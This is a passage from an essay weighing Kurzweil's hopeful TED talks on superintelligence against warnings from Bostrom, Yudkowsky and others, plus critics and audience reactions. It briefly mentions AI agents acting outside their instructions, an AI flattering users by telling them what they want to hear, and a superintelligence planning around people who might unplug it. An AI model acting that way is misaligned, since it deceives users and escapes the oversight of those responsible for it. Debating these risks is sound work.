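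In April 2026 another TED speaker presented the merger view: D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who had spent years building AI. He compared the present with the moment two billion years ago when two cells merged and made complex life possible. If people and AI stay separate, he said, "AI is not a tool. It's a replacement" (TED, *Bold ideas, big stakes*, 2026). According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he expected people to put off getting a brain chip for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because a colleague had one.

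The description of Phoenix's talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, urges people to "eat the AI", which compares us to a large cell that ate a smaller one. The smaller cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to its host and can no longer live on its own. Phoenix's comparison works just as well with people as the smaller cell.

### What Kurzweil grants

Kurzweil and the speakers who disagree with him all think superhuman AI is possible, and most of them think it is close. In Bostrom's survey of AI experts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Yudkowsky guessed that superhuman AI was at most two big breakthroughs away. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is earlier than the survey's, so he can't reassure anyone that there is plenty of time.

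Kurzweil also accepts that the danger is real. He mentions the peril of new technology in his TED talks but barely discusses it, and he has made his case about risk elsewhere. In December 2014, a few months before Bostrom's talk, he published *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* in *Time*, replying to two famous thinkers who had warned about AI. In a 2017 interview, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he called the risks of new technology "existential". He said he had gone from delight at its promise to alarm, and then to the view that we have a moral duty to continue developing it, because poverty and disease still cause so much suffering.

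### Would people and AI be separate?

Kurzweil's main reply is that AI will be part of us. In 2017 he said that smartphones are already "brain extenders" and that it makes little difference whether a device is inside or outside the body. But a phone mostly responds to its owner. An AI agent that works alone for hours is harder to think of as an extension of its owner's brain, because it makes many decisions the owner never sees.

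Harris answered the merger view first with a joke, that people usually work out whether a technology is safe before they stick it inside their heads. His serious objection was that building a superintelligence is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to a brain. He argued that companies and governments in a race will do the easier thing first, so superintelligence would come before the merger, as it does in Kurzweil's own timeline.

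A successful merger wouldn't remove the problem of alignment either. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects our thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s and asks where human decision-making will reside then. If the nonbiological part has bad aims, having it inside our heads offers little protection. Kurzweil seems to see this, because he says we should concentrate on making AI safe and aligned instead of relying on the distinction between humans and AI. He agrees with Bostrom on that point.

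According to Kahn, Musk and Altman hope to control AI by merging with it. This has the same timing problem, because it can only work if the brain link is ready before the machines it is supposed to control, or if something else controls them until then.

### Do good aims come with intelligence?

Kurzweil's "hopeful argument" relies on the market, not on the idea that a machine will become kind just by becoming clever. People build AI to solve real problems, he argues, and customers have to accept every step towards superintelligence. He concludes that AI will reflect our values, because in an important sense it "will *be* us".

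Customers reject products that obviously don't work, but they would accept Bostrom's smile machine. While it is weak, it is useful and amusing, so people would happily buy it, upgrade it and recommend it to friends. Its goal becomes dangerous only when it is powerful enough to ignore its customers. Customers can also reward the wrong thing. Kurzweil himself warns that AI may increasingly tell us what we want to hear, and a product that does this could sell very well.

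At TED2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that intelligence and consciousness are separate things that happen to go together in humans, according to Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026). He thinks AI will never be conscious. If he is right, we can't hope that a very intelligent machine will care about other conscious beings because it is conscious itself. The danger would remain, because a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal.

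### Can people correct mistakes as they appear?

In 2017 Kurzweil pointed to biotechnology as a model. Scientists drew up safety guidelines for it at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and he said that abuse of biotechnology, accidental or intentional, had harmed nobody since. That claim is hard to defend because 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, although Kurzweil might not call that abuse. The safety record is still very good. Kurzweil helped write similar principles for AI at Asilomar in 2017.

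Kurzweil expects governments to learn in the same way. He wrote in 2024 that early regulation is bound to contain mistakes, and that what matters is how fast policymakers can adapt. He also took comfort from the world having avoided nuclear war, which most people around him had thought almost inevitable when he was growing up. But nuclear weapons do nothing until someone decides to use them, whereas Yudkowsky fears a machine that could act against us as soon as it exists.

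Brockman made a more practical case for trial and error at TED2023. He said OpenAI had feared that people would use its technology to spread misinformation and influence elections, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam (MediaPost). If the company hadn't released the technology, it might have kept preparing for the wrong problem.

AI agents have since acted outside their instructions several times. Kurzweil could say that people noticed these failures and can learn from them, as they did with earlier technologies, while Yudkowsky could say that he would expect such failures before one that nobody can undo. The incidents don't show who is right, because the two disagree about machines much more capable than the ones involved.

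Kurzweil concedes that people won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He compares the superintelligence to a Go program so strong that the best human player couldn't entirely follow its reasons. This concession weakens his side of the argument, because people have to recognise a mistake before they can correct it. Research on "eliciting latent knowledge" tries to get an AI to tell us everything relevant that it knows. Kurzweil calls this research promising, but he doesn't say that it works yet.

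### Does slowing down help?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he didn't sign. He found "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He also argued that those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't, and that the world would lose benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. He wanted a more tailored approach but didn't describe one.

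Yudkowsky also thought the proposal was inadequate, but for the opposite reason. He told TED that humanity was too far behind to catch up in six months. He takes seriously Kurzweil's worry that some would refuse to pause, which is why his ban includes monitoring and the threat of force. Kurzweil has never explained how to stop the race, though he admits that military powers have strong incentives to compete for superintelligence and may neglect alignment as they do. This is a reason to seek an agreement, even though it also suggests one would fail.

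Kurzweil's favourite precedent, the Asilomar guidelines, also began with a pause. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could agree on how to do them safely. The Asilomar conference replaced the pause with guidelines the next year. Kurzweil could call the pause tailored, because it was short and covered only some experiments, but it doesn't fit well with his 2017 statement that slowing technology down is "not the right approach".

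In November 2026 Altman and Brockman, who are among the people building the most powerful systems, also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would need to answer Kurzweil's objections to the 2023 letter by finding a clear way to measure that ability and getting their competitors to accept the same limits. Altman has now backed both merging with AI and restricting it, which can be compatible because limits could allow time for a merger.

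## How audiences and critics received the two camps

There is little evidence of how TED audiences received either camp. Journalists described a few moments in the hall, someone on stage asked for a show of hands, and some online viewers wrote down what they noticed. Critics' views are better documented because they published their arguments and sometimes got replies.

### Reactions in the hall and online

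Lashinsky (2014), in *Dispatch from TED* for *Fortune*, described hybrid thinking in one sentence, saying that the brain would one day borrow power from the cloud as computers already do for a web search, and then added "Whoa." He listed it among things he hadn't known, along with the mating signals of fireflies and the origin of the swimmer's flip turn. Kurzweil had evidently impressed him, but Lashinsky didn't say whether he believed the prediction.

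The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, which was not a TED event, Kurzweil answered common misconceptions but did not answer his smartest critics, and that the audience "eats it up". People who attend a conference about the singularity probably already agree with him.

Applications to Singularity University are better evidence of enthusiasm, because applying takes effort. *The School of Future Knocks* (Gibson, 2009) reported that graduate students from more than 60 countries had applied within weeks of the announcement at TED. Some may have cared more about the school's links to Google and NASA than about the singularity. The school's executive director promised to focus on "the science, not the science fiction".

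The closest thing to a measurement of how audiences received the warnings is a show of hands at TED in April 2023. According to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023), most of the audience raised their hands when asked if AI excited them, and most did so again when asked if it scared them. At least some people must have raised their hands both times, so the audience didn't divide neatly into two camps. The vote also doesn't show whether people were scared of losing their jobs, of extinction, or of something else.

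MediaPost described an anxious audience of almost 2,000 people who laughed nervously when Brockman talked about Viagra spam. Online viewers of Yudkowsky's talk also noticed uncomfortable laughter, followed by a standing ovation. One viewer found it disturbing that people would applaud such a dire warning. Another found it hopeful, because they saw the audience as thanking someone for trying to save humanity. The audience may also have been applauding his sincerity, so the ovation doesn't show how many people agreed with him.

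TED's website once let viewers tag a talk with words such as "inspiring", "persuasive" and "unconvincing". A dataset that the Statistical Society of Canada offered for analysis lists how often viewers chose each tag for each talk. The published descriptions of the data don't give the counts for Kurzweil, Bostrom or Harris, so their talks can't be compared here. Such a comparison would be useful but imperfect, since viewers who tag talks may differ from those who don't.

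### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that laws like it, which extrapolate from the past, "will work until they don't", according to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

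Allen and Greaves mainly argued that a faster computer only runs today's programs faster, so a singularity would also need much smarter software. They thought nobody could write that software without first understanding human cognition, which would take a very long time because of what they called the complexity brake. According to the passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, this means that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. Allen and Greaves therefore thought that each advance in brain science makes the next one harder, whereas Kurzweil thinks each advance makes the next one easier.

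They also doubted that better brain scans would help much. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted their comparison with birds: you could not work out how a bird flies from a complete diagram of its anatomy, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only a 2001 essay. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his estimate that the compressed genome is about 50 million bytes. He estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections.

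- Design information: 50 million bytes × 8 = 400 million bits
- Connections per bit: 100 trillion ÷ 400 million = 250,000

The genome therefore can't specify each connection separately, and Kurzweil concluded that the brain repeats the same patterns on a huge scale. This is a good argument that the instructions are short, but weak evidence that they are easy to understand, since even a short computer program can behave in ways that take years to work out. Kurzweil acknowledged that the brain also gains a lot of information from experience, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

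AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three possible routes to human-level AI in Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of the three would succeed by 2045. AI Impacts found too little support for their claims about the speed of progress and wanted comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

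Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about the brain but wrong about building AI from scratch, because AI developers didn't wait for neuroscience. Kurzweil had raised this possibility in his reply, saying that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. That was a better answer than his argument about the genome, though it also undermined his reasons for studying the brain.

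Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are much more about the philosophy of technological change than about the technology itself. This describes the 2011 exchange well, since the two sides disagreed mainly about whether past progress predicts future progress. But AI has since succeeded without copying the brain, which is evidence against the complexity brake as a limit on AI, so evidence can settle at least part of such a dispute.

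### Marcus, Hofstadter and a friendlier sceptic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later spoke at TED2023, reviewed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* for the *New Yorker* in 2012. He thought its theory of the neocortex was neither new nor well supported. He said programmers had already built hierarchical pattern recognisers, and that these worked well only on narrow tasks such as reading handwritten postcodes.

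The complaint about narrow tasks soon looked dated. That same autumn, a neural network with many layers won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and today's language models also have many layers. Marcus's complaint about evidence has held up better. At TED in 2014, Kurzweil cited as evidence the girl who laughed when surgeons stimulated certain points in her brain. Her laughter suggests that those points are involved in humour, but not that they contain modules high in a hierarchy.

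Gibson quotes the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter as calling Kurzweil's ideas "the craziest sort of dog excrement", directly after Bill Gates's description of Kurzweil as "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Hofstadter had been more generous in a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, where he compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement and said the good and bad ideas were very hard to separate.

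Neither Hofstadter nor Gates gave an argument in the lines quoted, so the quotes don't help us decide. *Singularity Schtick* makes a similar point about Kurzweil's famous supporters: the author knows smart Catholics and Buddhists, but this doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. Hofstadter later changed his mind about how fast AI would advance. In a 2023 interview he said its progress terrified him, which put him closer to Yudkowsky than to Kurzweil.

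The neurologist Steven Novella (2009), who writes a sceptical blog, thought Kurzweil was "essentially correct" about AI, with his timing off by a few decades at most. He was much more critical of Kurzweil's diet of about 230 supplements, which he said lacked compelling evidence and was likely to do more harm than good. Novella's judgement fits the later record of Kurzweil's TED predictions.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

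The Australian economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* on a group blog in *Singularity draft review*. He complained that technological progress outside computing had become very slow, noting that his copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. A commenter replied that the delay was a legal problem, since a local publisher or a licensed download could have supplied the book much sooner.

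Quiggin did take Moore's law seriously, but he asked what cheap computing would do to the rest of the economy. His answer depended on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people use more of something when its price falls by 1%. He expected a thousandfold improvement in computing over twenty years. If the price halves ten times, small differences in elasticity have large effects:

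- Elasticity of 0.8: use grows 256-fold, and spending falls to a quarter
- Elasticity of 1: use grows 1,024-fold, and spending stays the same
- Elasticity of 1.2: use grows 4,096-fold, and spending quadruples

If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and stops adding much to growth. If it is above one, computing makes up more and more of the economy, which then grows at something like the speed of Moore's law. Ordinary growth of about 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the actual elasticity was slightly above one. He concluded that the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

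He also suggested that many problems might resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes exponentially more computation. In that case, exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear progress. This objection is serious because it holds even if hardware improves exactly as Kurzweil predicted.

Quiggin (2026) republished the review that October in *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a new subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away. He had found the old piece with the help of AI, "in its role as improved Google". Kurzweil had correctly predicted roughly this kind of search.

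The fusion comparison doesn't suit Kurzweil. People joke about fusion because its predicted date keeps moving back, but Kurzweil has predicted AGI for 2029 since 1999, and other people's forecasts have moved towards his. The comparison also came in the same month as OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers, and a system that can produce those is already superhuman in part of mathematics.

Six weeks later Quiggin was more cautious. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he described two possible futures. In one, superintelligent agents take over the economy. In the other, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely as they are, and he expected investors to lose most of the money they had put into giant data centres. He found the second slightly more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure". His position here is stronger than the fusion joke, because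 success in mathematics doesn't show that AI will speed up work that depends on slow physical processes.

### Critics of the warnings

Some critics thought Kurzweil worried too little. In October 2005, almost ten years before Bostrom's talk on superintelligence, Hibbard (2005) wrote in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that the book was good but failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. Kurzweil had described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences.

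Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, defended AI in his 2016 TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*. He said that engineers teach these systems more than they program them, and so can teach them our values. To build a legal assistant, he would teach it a body of law along with a sense of mercy and justice. He thought that to threaten humanity, an AI would need control over the whole world and would have to compete with us for resources. He added that we could always unplug it.

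Bostrom had already answered the last point by arguing that we may depend on the machine and that it could plan around us. Yudkowsky would answer the first by saying that training teaches a system to produce approved answers, which may not give it a sense of mercy. Booch presented competition for resources as an obstacle for the AI, but this point helps the warning camp, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear a contest with something much more capable.

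Booch also called worrying about superintelligence a dangerous distraction from the social problems that computing already causes. This argument was more persuasive in 2016, when human-level AI seemed further off. Some work also addresses both concerns, since developers need to control AI systems to prevent ordinary harm as well as extinction.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked Bostrom's book in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic bomb test, whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, which is equally a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance.

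Cegłowski also joked that Stephen Hawking's intelligence wouldn't help him get an unwilling cat into a carrier. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as magic. But people do get cats into carriers, and tigers into zoos, by working together and building tools, and a superintelligence could do the same.

At TED2023 Yejin Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, argued that even the latest language models badly lacked common sense and human values. In one of her examples, five pieces of clothing take five hours to dry in the sun, and GPT-4 calculated that thirty would take thirty hours. Axios reports that she compared making models ever bigger to trying to reach the moon by adding an inch at a time to the world's tallest building.

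Today's leading models answer puzzles like this easily. Their success doesn't entirely refute Choi, because developers also trained the models to reason through a problem before answering, in addition to making them bigger. Her other concern, about values, is still open. She mentioned Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns people into paperclips, and said that a rule against killing humans wouldn't be enough, because the AI might kill all the trees instead. On that point she was closer to Bostrom than to Booch.

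Other critics have compared each camp to a religion. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls Kurzweil the leading spokesman for "AI messianism". According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called people who fear AI a "cult". The article also describes a rival religion among the engineers on Andreessen's side. These comparisons may explain why people hold their beliefs so strongly, but they don't show that either belief is false.

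### Yudkowsky's delivery

Some of the harshest comments on Yudkowsky's talk came from people who agreed with him. One admirer, who credited him with bringing them into the field, called him a poor public speaker and feared he would polarise people. The admirer argued that listeners who disliked his manner would look for reasons to disagree, and that governments would struggle to regulate AI if half the experts were hostile. The admirer wanted him to improve quickly or step aside.

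Another viewer thought Yudkowsky's lack of polish helped because he came across as a scientist warning of disaster, with no interest in his own status, while a smoother speaker might have seemed to have a hidden motive. Others liked his chess comparison but advised him to leave out nanotechnology, which they thought sounded too much like science fiction.

The admirer's evidence was that commentators often mentioned Yudkowsky with obvious irritation. But Yudkowsky was also the best-known person making the most extreme case, so he would have attracted more hostility than others even with a perfect delivery. The admirer acknowledged this but still thought Yudkowsky provoked more anger than Tegmark or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Tegmark and Hinton make milder claims, so the comparison doesn't show whether people were reacting to Yudkowsky's manner or his message. A fair test would have different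 speakers give the same talk to similar audiences.

### Does the TED format favour one camp?

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, attacked TED in his August 2012 *New Republic* essay *The Naked and the TED*, accusing the organization of making ideas famous regardless of their quality. One of his main targets was *Hybrid Reality*, a short book published by TED, in which Ayesha and Parag Khanna announced an age of humans merging with technology. Two years later, Kurzweil presented hybrid thinking on TED's main stage.

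In December 2013 Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar complaint at a TEDx event, one of the local conferences that TED licenses. He said a potential donor had turned down an astrophysicist whose presentation didn't inspire him, and had told the astrophysicist to be more like the writer Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton called TED "middlebrow megachurch infotainment". He accepted that computing was accelerating but thought culture was slowing down, and he wanted more work on the hard political and economic problems that inspiring talks leave out.

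In 2014 Lashinsky, who admired TED's organisation, similarly found too much self-congratulation there. Regulars kept asking him, "with all the fervor of the faithful", if he would return. Regulars this enthusiastic may well be generous to any speaker, which is another reason not to read much into applause.

Bostrom and Harris drew more views per talk than Kurzweil, so frightening TED talks attract viewers at least as well as hopeful ones. Harris complained that his audience would enjoy the thought of extinction by AI. Morozov and Bratton's criticism fits both camps better if it is about excitement in general, not just hope.

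The lack of scrutiny affects the two camps differently. Kurzweil gives dates, so people can check his predictions once those dates pass, but TED invited him back twice after his predictions for 2010 had failed. The warnings mostly come without dates, and Bostrom's argument sets no deadline that could show it to be wrong. Audiences have to judge it on its reasoning, which is difficult in a short talk with no opponent.

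TED did provide some scrutiny in 2023, when Anderson questioned both Brockman and Yudkowsky on stage and the audience heard them and Marcus in a single session. Online viewers, however, can easily watch just one of the three talks. Axios noted that the early AI talks that year paid less attention to nearer problems, such as jobs and the possibility that AI would help people who were already rich and powerful while harming those already marginalised.
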